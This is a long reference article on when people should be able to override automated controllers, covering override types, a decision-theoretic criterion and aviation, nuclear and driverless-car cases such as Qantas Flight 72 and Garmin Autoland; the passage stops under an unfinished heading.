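# Human override of automated controllers by untrained or unsupervised operators

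## What it means to override an automated controller

An automated controller is a system that measures a process and acts on it without waiting for a person. Examples include home thermostats, aircraft autopilots and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes automation as sensors, computer logic and mechanical actuators joined into control loops. Many controllers run a control sequence, an ordered set of actions in response to a condition. If pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit falls too far, sensors register the drop, the logic compares the reading with a fixed limit, and the actuators start emergency pumps that send water to the core.

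Sheridan and Nadler argue that automation turns the operator into a supervisor, who plans the task, programs the computer, watches it work and intervenes when it fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. An override is one such intervention, a human action that stops, replaces, blocks or releases what the controller is doing.

### Four ways to intervene

The simplest override stops the sequence, as when a shopper presses the red button on an escalator. A person can also replace the controller's commands while leaving it switched on. A driver on cruise control does this by pressing the accelerator to pass a lorry, and the car returns to its set speed afterwards. A person can block a sequence before it starts, as a householder does by switching off the heating timer before going on holiday. Finally, a person can release a controller from a cautious hold. For example, a printer halts because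 it estimates that the ink is low, and its owner presses "continue".

Some controllers include a step in which the operator can block an action before it happens. At one point on the scale of automation levels that Sheridan and Nadler reproduce, the computer selects an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. A person who is distracted for that whole time has in effect approved the action.

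Releasing a hold carries a different risk from other kinds of override, because a controller that has stopped and is waiting has usually already taken the cautious option. A needless hold mostly causes delay, but releasing a justified one removes the protection it gave.

### Override and requested takeover

Control can also pass to a person at the controller's request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without driver input at up to 130 km/h, calls a request for the driver to take back the driving a "transition demand". It defines a "system override" as a driver input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. Drivers may override at any time. If a driver does not respond to a transition demand, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", an automatic procedure for reducing the danger, which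 can include stopping.

These cases differ in who has to notice the problem. When a controller requests a takeover, it has detected its own limit, and the person has to respond in time. Someone who overrides a controller has to detect the problem unaided, while the machine may appear to be working normally. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for AI systems. It uses "handover" for taking control when a system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, and "error detection" for spotting bad behaviour and deciding whether to override it.

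Some controllers give up control without a useful request for the operator to take over. In 1994, ice built up on the wings of a Simmons Airlines ATR-72 near Chicago. The crew could see the ice but did not know that the autopilot was counteracting a growing tendency to turn right. The crew did not override the autopilot. It disengaged, as designed, when it reached the limit of what it could correct, which gave them control when it was hardest to use. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right, and the surprised crew never regained control.

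### Departure, lack of training, lack of supervision

Breaking procedure, not knowing the system and working unsupervised are separate conditions, and an operator can meet any one of them without the others. After an accident, it is easy to treat them as one failing.

An operator departs from procedure by doing something other than the written or drilled response, whether deliberately or not. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018), a paper on human reliability analysis in nuclear plants, uses the psychologist James Reason's classification of errors. In a slip, the operator means to turn one switch and turns its neighbour. In a lapse, the operator forgets a step. A mistake is a faulty plan, often based on a wrong understanding of the situation. A violation is a knowing deviation from safe practice.

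An untrained operator is a person in control of a system who has had no training on that system, or none on the function or situation at hand. By this definition, a veteran airline captain is untrained when the autopilot enters a mode that the airline's course did not cover.

An override is unsupervised when no second person with knowledge and authority checks it before it takes effect. It is still unsupervised if a colleague is in the room but does not understand the system, or if a manager reads the log the next morning.

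Some invented cases show how the conditions come apart:

- Two qualified reactor operators keep a pump running although the written procedure tells them to stop it, and their shift supervisor, who knows the plant well, agrees beforehand. This is a departure from procedure by trained and supervised people.
- A new employee works through an emergency checklist line by line while an experienced operator confirms each step. The employee is untrained, but follows the procedure under supervision.
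- A qualified operator alone on a night shift carries out the prescribed shutdown correctly. Only the supervision is missing.

Real accidents seldom isolate a single condition. Sheridan and Nadler judged 38 failures against four causes (design, procedure, management and training) and marked more than one cause for 29 of them. If an accident involved an untrained person who was working alone and departed from procedure, it cannot by itself show which of these factors caused it. Evidence that varies one condition while holding the others steady is therefore valuable even when there is little of it.

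Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation as separate parts of a person's capacity to intervene. They also require that a workable intervention exist at that moment. A person can have an override button and permission to press it without knowing what will happen afterward.

### Commission and omission

An error of commission is a wrong action that makes matters worse, and an error of omission is a failure to take a needed action. He and colleagues give three examples of commission in a reactor: stopping safety-injection pumps, closing valves, and blocking the signals that start equipment automatically. Each of these is a false override if the controller was acting correctly. The corresponding error of omission is leaving a failing controller in charge.

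An operator can also depart from procedure by not overriding the controller soon enough. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in its rightmost engine near California. The autopilot steered left to hold the aircraft level. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he tried to diagnose the fault, and he missed the few signs of how much the autopilot was compensating. Eventually the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped. He regained control at 9,500 feet and landed safely at San Francisco. According to Sheridan and Nadler, the crew's training called for manual takeover in such an event.

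Both kinds of error can occur in the same accident. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 over the Florida Everglades were busy with a faulty landing-gear light. Someone had inadvertently switched off the autopilot's altitude hold, and nobody noticed as the aircraft slowly descended into the swamp. Switching off the hold was a slip of commission, and failing to restore it was an omission. Sheridan and Nadler also fault the cockpit design for giving the crew poor feedback about the autopilot's state.

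Safety analysts know much more about omissions than about wrong actions. The nuclear industry uses models called probabilistic safety assessments to estimate the chance of a serious accident. Most of these treat a human response as either carried out correctly or not carried out at all, because a procedure lists the actions an operator might omit, while the wrong actions someone might take are, as He and colleagues report, virtually unlimited. In 2017 they surveyed plants and technical organisations about harmful actions that operators take after an accident has begun. Of the 17 that answered this question, 4 explicitly modelled such actions and their effects. Another 7 allowed for them when estimating error rates, though it was unclear whether they traced the effects, and 6 left them out.

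He and colleagues also expect recovery to be harder after a mistake than after a slip. An operator who hits the wrong switch still has the right intention and may soon see the error. An operator who has misread the situation may take the plant's response as confirmation and carry on.

### When a power to override helps

Both overriding automation and failing to override it have caused disasters. Sheridan and Nadler, drawing on a 2004 book by Asaf Degani, note that some crews have disengaged automation in an emergency and then recovered wrongly or too slowly, while others have left it engaged when it could not handle the situation. Listing accidents of either kind therefore settles little, because the comparison depends on how often each kind occurs and how much harm it does.

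Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, put the choice into numbers. Their criterion, which comes from expected-value decision theory, tells a designer whether a human or a machine is the better choice for detecting failures. It needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. A simpler relative of this criterion fits the case in which the machine keeps control and a person may overrule it. The power to override helps when

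**p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × M**

Here p is the chance that the controller is wrong on a given occasion, h is the chance that the person then overrides it correctly, and L is the loss that a correct override averts. When the controller is right, f is the chance that the person overrides it anyway, and M is the loss that this false override causes. The left side is the average loss that overrides avert per occasion, and the right side is the average loss they add. Reliability analysts call both f and 1 − h human error probabilities.

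Suppose, for illustration, that the controller is wrong on 1% of occasions (p = 0.01), the person catches and corrects 90% of those errors (h = 0.9), and the two losses are equal (L = M). The left side is then 0.009 × L and the right side is 0.99 × f × L, so the power to override helps only if f, the rate at which the person intervenes when the controller is right, is below about 0.9%. Over 10,000 occasions, the controller is wrong 100 times and the person corrects 90 of those errors. If the person also wrongly intervenes on 2% of the 9,900 occasions when the controller is right, that adds 198 false overrides, and the power to override does more harm than good even though the person catches most real failures.

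The same condition is easier to check against records when stated as the share of overrides that are correct. If a correct override prevents as much loss as a false one causes, the power to override helps only when more than half of overrides are correct. If a correct override prevents ten times as much loss as a false one causes, more than one in eleven is enough.

A more reliable controller makes the test harder to pass, because there are fewer failures to correct and more occasions when a person can only interfere. The test is easier to pass when a controller failure would be very severe or irreversible, because L then includes all the damage that nobody can repair afterwards. The table gives the highest tolerable f in illustrative cases, with h held at 0.9.

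| Chance the controller is wrong (p) | Highest f if L = M | Highest f if L = 100 × M |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.9% |

The severity of a controller failure supports override only if a wrong override would do much less harm. Stopping emergency pumps that a reactor core needs can be as irreversible as the worst controller failure, so M is large too. When the controller is holding a system as a precaution, a wrong override may do more harm than the controller's error. Suppose that half of a driverless car's stops are needless, and that a needless stop does a hundredth of the harm of a crash. If the person still releases the car from 90% of the needless stops (h = 0.9), the power to override reduces expected harm only if they wrongly release it from fewer than about 0.9% of the justified stops.

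The 90% value for h may also be too high. MITRE, a US research organisation, cites work by Curry and Gai (1976) that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and taking corrective action. If the chance of success is the same at each stage, it must be about 96.5% to give 90% overall. People who mostly watch the controller may also lose skill and awareness of the process, in which case h would fall as the controller improves.

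A designer also cannot set h and f independently. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until it justifies acting. Someone who acts on weaker evidence will catch more real failures but also make more false overrides. Better displays or training may help people catch more failures without making more false overrides, whereas telling people to be bolder mostly increases both.

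The inequality optimistically assumes that a failed attempt to correct a bad controller does no more harm than doing nothing, and it leaves out the burden of changing who is in control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes that burden in a formal model, where an override may not be worth the mental effort unless the person is already highly engaged. Granting the power to override is also a different decision from using it. An operator who sees smoke has evidence that the designer lacked, so the chance that the controller is wrong at that moment may be far above its long-run average.

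There are three main views on who should have the final say. The first is that the person should, because controllers fail in ways their designers did not foresee. The second is that override should be restricted, because mistaken overrides may do more harm than correct ones prevent. The third, which owes much to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that how well either arrangement works depends largely on design and organisation. The views differ on four questions: whether the harm comes from departing from procedure, how time pressure affects the decision to override, what happens when the person in control is untrained, and whether a second person or the machine should check an override.

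## The case for leaving the final decision to a person

People who want a person to have the final say argue that engineers can prepare a controller only for the conditions they think of, and an operator may be the first to meet one they missed. The operator can also compare instruments, look out of the window or call for advice, and so find out that the controller is acting on false information.

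Supporters of human override also argue that if an airline and a court will hold the captain responsible for a flight, the captain needs enough authority to change its outcome. Otherwise the captain answers for decisions that a designer made years earlier.

Finally, the goal itself can become wrong. An autopilot steering towards a distant airport will keep doing so after a passenger has a heart attack, because its instructions do not cover passengers' health. Someone has to decide that a nearer airport is now the better destination.

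### Billings and the pilot's authority

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, gave this view its best-known form, which he called human-centred automation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he reasoned that pilots are responsible for safety and must therefore be in command. To command, they have to be involved in the flight, and to be involved, they need to know what the automation is doing. So he wanted automation that pilots could monitor and predict. Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* quotes his call for "simplicity, clarity and intuitiveness" in its design.

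Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, drew on experience with highly automated aircraft and extended the principles of human-centered automation to air traffic management. In a later book, he traced the main problems to automation that was complex, tightly coupled, autonomous and opaque, and proposed a more cooperative relationship between people and machines. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, warns that technology can end up driving the design in a field with so much technical skill. *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Guidelines* (2021), a MITRE review of research and accident analyses, urges designers of autonomous aircraft to apply what airlines learned in the twentieth century.

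US law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation (14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, eCFR). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required", without prior approval. "This part" is Part 91, the general operating and flight rules, so the power does not cover all aviation law. According to *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of the manual for pilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a pilot who uses this power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance. US reactor operators have a comparable emergency power.

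However, this authority applies only to rules. A pilot may leave an assigned altitude in an emergency, but section 91.3 does not require manufacturers to build aircraft whose computers the pilot can always override.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the flight from its recorders and interviews with the crew, and published its final report, *In-flight upset*, in 2011.

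The aircraft had three identical units that measured its motion and the air around it, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight control computers monitored it and could lower the nose. The pilots had no direct mechanical link to the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Their sidesticks sent electrical signals to the computers, which moved the elevators.

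At 12:40:26 local time, at 37,000 feet, one unit began to send brief bursts of wrong values without marking its air data as invalid. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control. Warnings sounded that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. None of the many messages on the warning screen pointed to a problem with the flight controls.

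The flight computers were still using data from the faulty unit. They normally averaged the angle of attack from that unit and one other. If either reading differed sharply from the rest, the computers set it aside and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next reading as valid, so a second burst of bad data at that moment could get through. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with a false reading of 50.6°, which averaged with the true reading of 2.3° to about 26°. The computers treated that value as a sign of an impending stall, and two protective functions together commanded 10° of elevator movement to push the nose down.

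The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then behaved normally, and he climbed back to 37,000 feet. The crew were working through the instructions on the warning screen when the nose dropped again, less than three minutes after the first pitch-down.

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Local time | 12:42:27 | 12:45:08 |
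| Steepest nose-down angle | 8.4° | about 3.5° |
| Time during which the sidestick had no effect | about 1.8 seconds | about 2.8 seconds |
| Height lost | 690 feet in 23 seconds | 400 feet in 15 seconds |

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

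The crew feared further pitch-downs and diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. They could not trust the warning screen, and advice from the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney did not clear the fault. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand, descended cautiously and landed at 13:32, about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The accident closely fits the argument about unforeseen conditions. Airbus had reviewed the design, assessed its safety and tested it in simulators without finding the flaw. The captain spotted the bad data by comparing instruments. He had the legal authority to act, and the ATSB judged his sidestick inputs prompt and measured, but for a short time he could not make the aircraft respond to them.

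The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit during the preceding two minutes. The switch was within reach, but they had no indication that they should use it, and the investigators did not think most crews would have done so. In December 2008 the same fault struck another Qantas A330. By then Airbus had issued a procedure for it, and the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, which removed the danger of a pitch-down. The second crew had the same switch but had been told when to use it, which supports Billings's claim that command depends on information.

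The harm done by the two seconds without control is harder to judge. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, and any pilot would have needed part of that time to react, so some people would probably have hit the ceiling even if the sidestick had worked throughout. The investigators also mention that a startled pilot can pull too hard and make the recovery more violent.

This was the only known failure of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. The same flight limits protect aircraft from pilots' mistakes, so anyone arguing that pilots should be able to cancel them has to account for the stalls the limits have prevented.

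### Replaying what the controller would have done

To measure how much people improve on a controller, engineers have to compare each intervention with what would have happened without it. They can estimate this with counterfactual simulation, running the controller's software forward from the moment the person took over as if nobody had intervened.

If they do this for every intervention, they can add up the harm that people averted and subtract the harm that people caused. The result estimates the left side of the earlier inequality minus the right side, without separate figures for how often the controller or the person is wrong. Failures that the person missed do not affect the total, because they would have ended the same way without an override.

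*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to test drives by Waymo, the driverless-car company that employed the researchers. During 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over at any time. The study also covers 65,000 miles driven without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020.

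For each takeover, the researchers gave the car's recorded position, motion and sensor data to the software version it had been running, and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. Another driver might have braked if the Waymo car had behaved differently, so when they found an overlap, they replaced the other person's recorded path with a model of how people react to avoid a collision and ran the simulation again. If the simulation still produced a collision, they estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

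The cars had 20 real contacts with other vehicles or people, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In another 27 cases, about one for every 226,000 miles, the operator took over and avoided a contact that the simulation predicted would otherwise have happened. In two of the real contacts the operator had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a moderately worse outcome without the takeover. The researchers counted these two as simulated contacts, so their published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated.

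None of the 47 collisions was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although five of the simulated ones would probably have set off an airbag. In four simulated cases, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its indicator on. The operator took over each time, but in the simulations without the takeover, the car turned and the two vehicles collided.

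More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Waymo counted every exit from automated driving, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety, so these takeovers were not all false overrides. Many that prevented nothing may also have done no harm. But Schwall and colleagues do not separately count the contacts that operators caused by taking over. Their results are good evidence that operators prevented some harm, but do not measure the net value of the power to override.

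The results also depend on the model of other people's behaviour, which produced a single fixed reaction to each situation. In one simulated collision, a car travelling the wrong way at night hit the stopped Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not swerve. If that driver had swerved, there would have been no collision for the operator to prevent. The model could also miss a collision that a distracted driver might have caused. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checks its simulator against tests on a closed course. In it, the company accepts that neither simulation nor road driving alone is enough to judge whether a car is ready.

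More recent work covers parts of the same problem:

- *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software from records of takeovers, separates those in which the software drove badly from those with other causes, such as rubbish on the road. A replay needs this distinction if it is to explain why people intervene.
- *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from recorded crashes and simulates how an automated car would have fared in them. It asks what a different vehicle would have done, and leaves human intervention out.
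- Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, classified 183 interventions by safety drivers in Las Vegas from video, without replaying them. The safety drivers were overruling people who were learning to drive the cars remotely, not an automated controller. The analysis also kept only interventions that the safety driver was right to make, so it cannot show how often such drivers intervene needlessly.

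### Famous rescues and unrecorded ones

The main objection to this view is that its best examples are chosen because they succeeded. People remember the 1977 recovery at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio because it worked. When an equally bold intervention fails, investigators classify it as human error, and nobody cites it as a reason to trust operators.

The people in the successful cases also tend to be unusually capable. The Qantas captain had 13,592 flying hours, including 2,453 in command of A330s. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, taught them defensive driving and the dangers of fatigue, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. The operators did not have to steer or navigate, so they could give their full attention to watching for trouble. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, and warn against generalising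 from them. These cases therefore support giving the final say to trained and alert people, but are weak evidence about anyone else.

Defenders of human authority reply that most good interventions leave no record, because nothing happens afterwards. The A330 in the 2008 accident had the same fault, in the same unit, in September 2006. The crew on that earlier flight saw an intermittent fault light and switched off the air data after about 30 minutes. Maintenance staff tested the unit and found nothing wrong, and the matter went no further, which the ATSB considered reasonable. No one can know whether the crew prevented a pitch-down, and without the later accident few people would have had reason to ask. The 27 contacts that Waymo's operators averted would also be missing from any count of crashes.

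The reply is right that accident records undercount good interventions, but they undercount bad ones too. A driver who brakes for nothing, or a pilot who disconnects a healthy autopilot, usually causes no accident. Confidential reporting can reveal some of both kinds, and Dekker notes that Billings himself was one of the main people behind the US scheme for aviation. However, people choose what to report, so even a large collection of reports cannot show how often an override helps. Finding that out would require operators to log every intervention and engineers to replay them all.

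## The case for restricting human override

Proponents of restricting human override argue that some accidents happen too fast for an operator to notice a fault, identify it and choose a response. In other cases, operators have time but lack the training to judge whether the controller is wrong. Because operators are unlikely to choose well in either situation, proponents say a safe design should withhold the override, delay it or limit its range.

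The case for restricting override covers only situations that designers can define in advance and in which the controller will be right far more often than the person overruling it. Stress is one reason to expect even trained people to do worse than the controller. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, was fighting Iranian vessels when its AEGIS air-defence system detected an aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew did not override an automatic action, since the decision to fire was already theirs, but the incident shows that trained people can badly misread a system that is working.

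### Time criteria in nuclear plants

When engineers try to show that a reactor can survive an accident, many regulators do not let them assume that operators will act in the first minutes. Automatic equipment has to cover that period.

Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically after any fast-acting fault and need no human help for about 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when the operator has an indication of the fault. The association of western European regulators also uses 30 minutes but counts from the fault itself, which gives operators slightly less time.

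A time criterion restricts what designers may assume, but an operator who understands the fault after five minutes may still act. A separate ONR principle does restrict override. Under it, operators should be able to start safety functions themselves but unable to negate a correct safety action. This is difficult to apply because designers have to decide beforehand how the equipment will distinguish a correct action from a mistaken one.

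The United States considered a similar time rule for more than twenty years. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified generic issue B-17, which covered how much time operators needed for emergency actions and which actions should be automatic. One concern was the water supply after a pipe break. Emergency pumps first draw from a storage tank. At some plants operators had to switch them by hand to recirculated water before the tank ran out, and they had less time to do so after a larger break.

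An industry group was meanwhile drafting a standard, later called ANSI/ANS-58.8, for calculating whether operators would have enough time to respond to a fault. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes the method. The designer starts with the time between a fault and the moment the plant exceeds a design limit, then subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect. The designer also subtracts an initial period in which only automatic systems can be relied on, which is longer for rarer and more severe faults. If the time left is too short for the operator's actions, allowing at least 45 seconds for each manipulation, the action has to be automatic.

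Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault would exceed the limit in 20 minutes, the alarm sounds after one minute and the pumps need two minutes to take effect. That leaves 17 minutes. If the opening period takes up ten of those, the operator has seven minutes for four manipulations that need three, so the designer may leave the action to the operator. If the fault would exceed the limit in 12 minutes, only nine minutes remain after the delays. That is shorter than the opening period, so the action must be automatic.

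To test the draft, Beare and colleagues recorded 24 groups of operators from three utilities as they responded to ten simulated faults in a boiling water reactor. Response times generally fell within the draft's limits, but they did not vary systematically with the severity of the fault, although the draft allowed more time for more severe faults. This is weak evidence against the longer allowances, because only one of the ten faults belonged to the most severe category and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real accident. Limited data on omitted actions gave an error rate above 5%.

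In March 1982, NRC staff estimated the value of more automation. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, they assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later.

These figures help explain why restricting override is appealing. If operators also wrongly overrode the controls on 1% of demands, a rate the staff did not estimate, 10,000 demands would produce about 100 false overrides and only one controller failure for them to correct. Even operators who corrected every failure would do more harm than good unless a failure was about 100 times as harmful as a false override.

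The staff estimated that a solution would cost $72 million across 143 plants and avert 7,800 man-rem (radiation dose summed over everyone exposed), less than 3% of the total they projected. The averted dose looks too low given their own assumptions. They attributed all of one portion of the risk to operators' errors in the early period and assumed that half of operators' early actions would become automatic. Roughly half of that portion should therefore have disappeared, but their total matches a calculation that removes only 5% of it. Treating the later period in the same way gives a benefit nearly five times as large. The staff warned that a better analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, and they gave the issue medium priority.

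### Why the NRC added no requirements

The American Nuclear Society published the standard as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) and revised it in 1994. The following year, NRC staff proposed to close B-17 by endorsing the new edition. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996) lists the committee's concerns, including that the minimum times had no technical basis and that simulator results did not show them to be suitably cautious.

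In March 2000 the staff resolved the issue without new requirements. They pointed to changes since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, such as better training, simulators that matched each plant and a study of accident risks at every plant. New emergency procedures also let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. The staff argued that further automation would not be cost-effective or make the public substantially safer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000).

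This outcome somewhat weakens the case for restriction. The NRC had a time rule available but could not establish that the rule's numbers were right, and relied on better-prepared operators instead. The standard's current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and document the time manual actions require.

The NRC was much less willing to let plants replace existing automation with people. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned plant owners about a recent increase in such changes and criticised Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey for shortening the time operators had to switch the water supply. The owner assumed operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure of an important valve, and crew tests left out the extra steps this failure would require.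 The owner had also failed to consider how operators' mistakes might lengthen the response.

### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Aircraft designers can leave a pilot in control while limiting what the controls will do. Under envelope protection, computers keep the aircraft within a range of speeds, angles and loads that the designers judge safe.

Kahn and colleagues contrast the two largest makers of airliners. Airbus uses hard limits, which in normal operation prevent any sidestick movement from taking the aircraft outside the safe range. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn or resist the pilot but give way if the pilot insists. An Airbus A320 stops rolling at a bank angle of 67°, however far the pilot pushes the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back beyond 35°, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

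| | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge of the safe range | The computers block the command | The pilot feels resistance or gets a warning, and can continue |
| Guiding principle | Automation must not lead the aircraft out of the safe range | The pilot is the final authority |
| When the pilot is wrong | The limit can prevent a loss of control | The pilot can push through the limit |
| When the limit is wrong | The pilot may be unable to act | The pilot can overrule it |

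An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. A Boeing pilot has to judge how hard to pull, but can overload the wings if that is the only way to miss the mountain, risking damage to avoid a certain crash.

Kahn and colleagues regard neither approach as inherently better, and note that both makers' aircraft have good safety records. Those records don't show the effect of the limits alone, because the aircraft also differ in their displays, controls and pilot training. Airbus's principles also bar automation from working against the pilot within the normal range, except when safety absolutely requires it. The two makers therefore disagree only about the edge of the range, which airline pilots seldom reach.

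### Taking control to avoid the ground

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or focus on a target and fail to notice the ground approaching. Limits on control inputs do not help a pilot who is not using the controls. NASA, the US Air Force and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which briefly takes over flying the aircraft.

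Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled wings level and pulled up hard. It compares this recovery path with a stored terrain map, allowing a safety margin. As long as the path clears the margin, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is flying very low. As the path nears the margin, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, the computer flies the recovery, then returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

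The system waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible. By then, a pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up, so waiting keeps needless interventions rare. This fits the designers' priorities, which were first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions.

Auto-GCAS can recover the aircraft without the pilot's consent, but a conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick. It is therefore a milder restriction than a hard limit.

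The Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on F-16s in 2014. Two years later, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and Auto-GCAS pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten F-16 pilots.

These rescues are better evidence than most because flight recordings show an aircraft heading for the ground with no sign of a recovery by the pilot. But a count of rescues excludes needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent.

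### One button for a passenger

If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the passengers may not know how to fly it. Garmin Autoland lets them start an automatic landing by pressing one button. It can also start by itself if it detects no activity from the pilot, or after a sustained automatic descent in response to low cabin pressure. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* dates the system's first certification to May 2020, on a Piper turboprop.

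According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the autopilot and automatic throttle hold the aircraft level, or make it climb if terrain is close, while the computer chooses an airport. The choice depends on factors such as runway length, wind and rain. The system then flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Passengers can talk to air traffic control through a touchscreen, which Garmin designed to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, said the company did not want "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do". The passenger only has to recognise that the pilot can no longer fly.

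Restricting override is easiest to justify when Garmin's Autoland is landing a plane whose pilot has collapsed. An untrained passenger is unlikely to correct a fault in the landing system and could easily cause one. The same reasoning let Garmin meet a lower reliability standard than airliners' automatic landing systems, which need two or three copies of important equipment. Without Autoland, the plane will probably crash, so even a less reliable system greatly improves the odds.

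The first reported emergency use of Garmin Autoland, on 20 December 2025, did not fit these assumptions. A Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio in a synthetic voice, flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely.

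The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the announcement was false and both pilots remained able to fly. In a statement quoted in Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time*, the company said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. It also mentioned the system's all-or-nothing design, and said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

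The operator says the pilots chose only to leave Autoland running, though the headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* could suggest that they started it. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the event, so this explanation comes from their employer.

Their decision exposed limits that would hardly matter to a passenger. In a recording, one of the pilots said that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to get their other channels back. The system also cannot abandon a landing and circle for another attempt, a limit the aircraft's manual does not mention. The manual permits Autoland only when the pilots are incapacitated. The operator replied that pilots may depart from any rule in an emergency, so a crew used the legal authority that Billings valued to justify leaving a machine in control.

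*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reports only one recorded real-world activation, in which the system completed a landing in difficult conditions. Nobody has yet had to press the passenger's button in an emergency, so it is unknown how well a frightened passenger would use it.

### When a locked system has bad data

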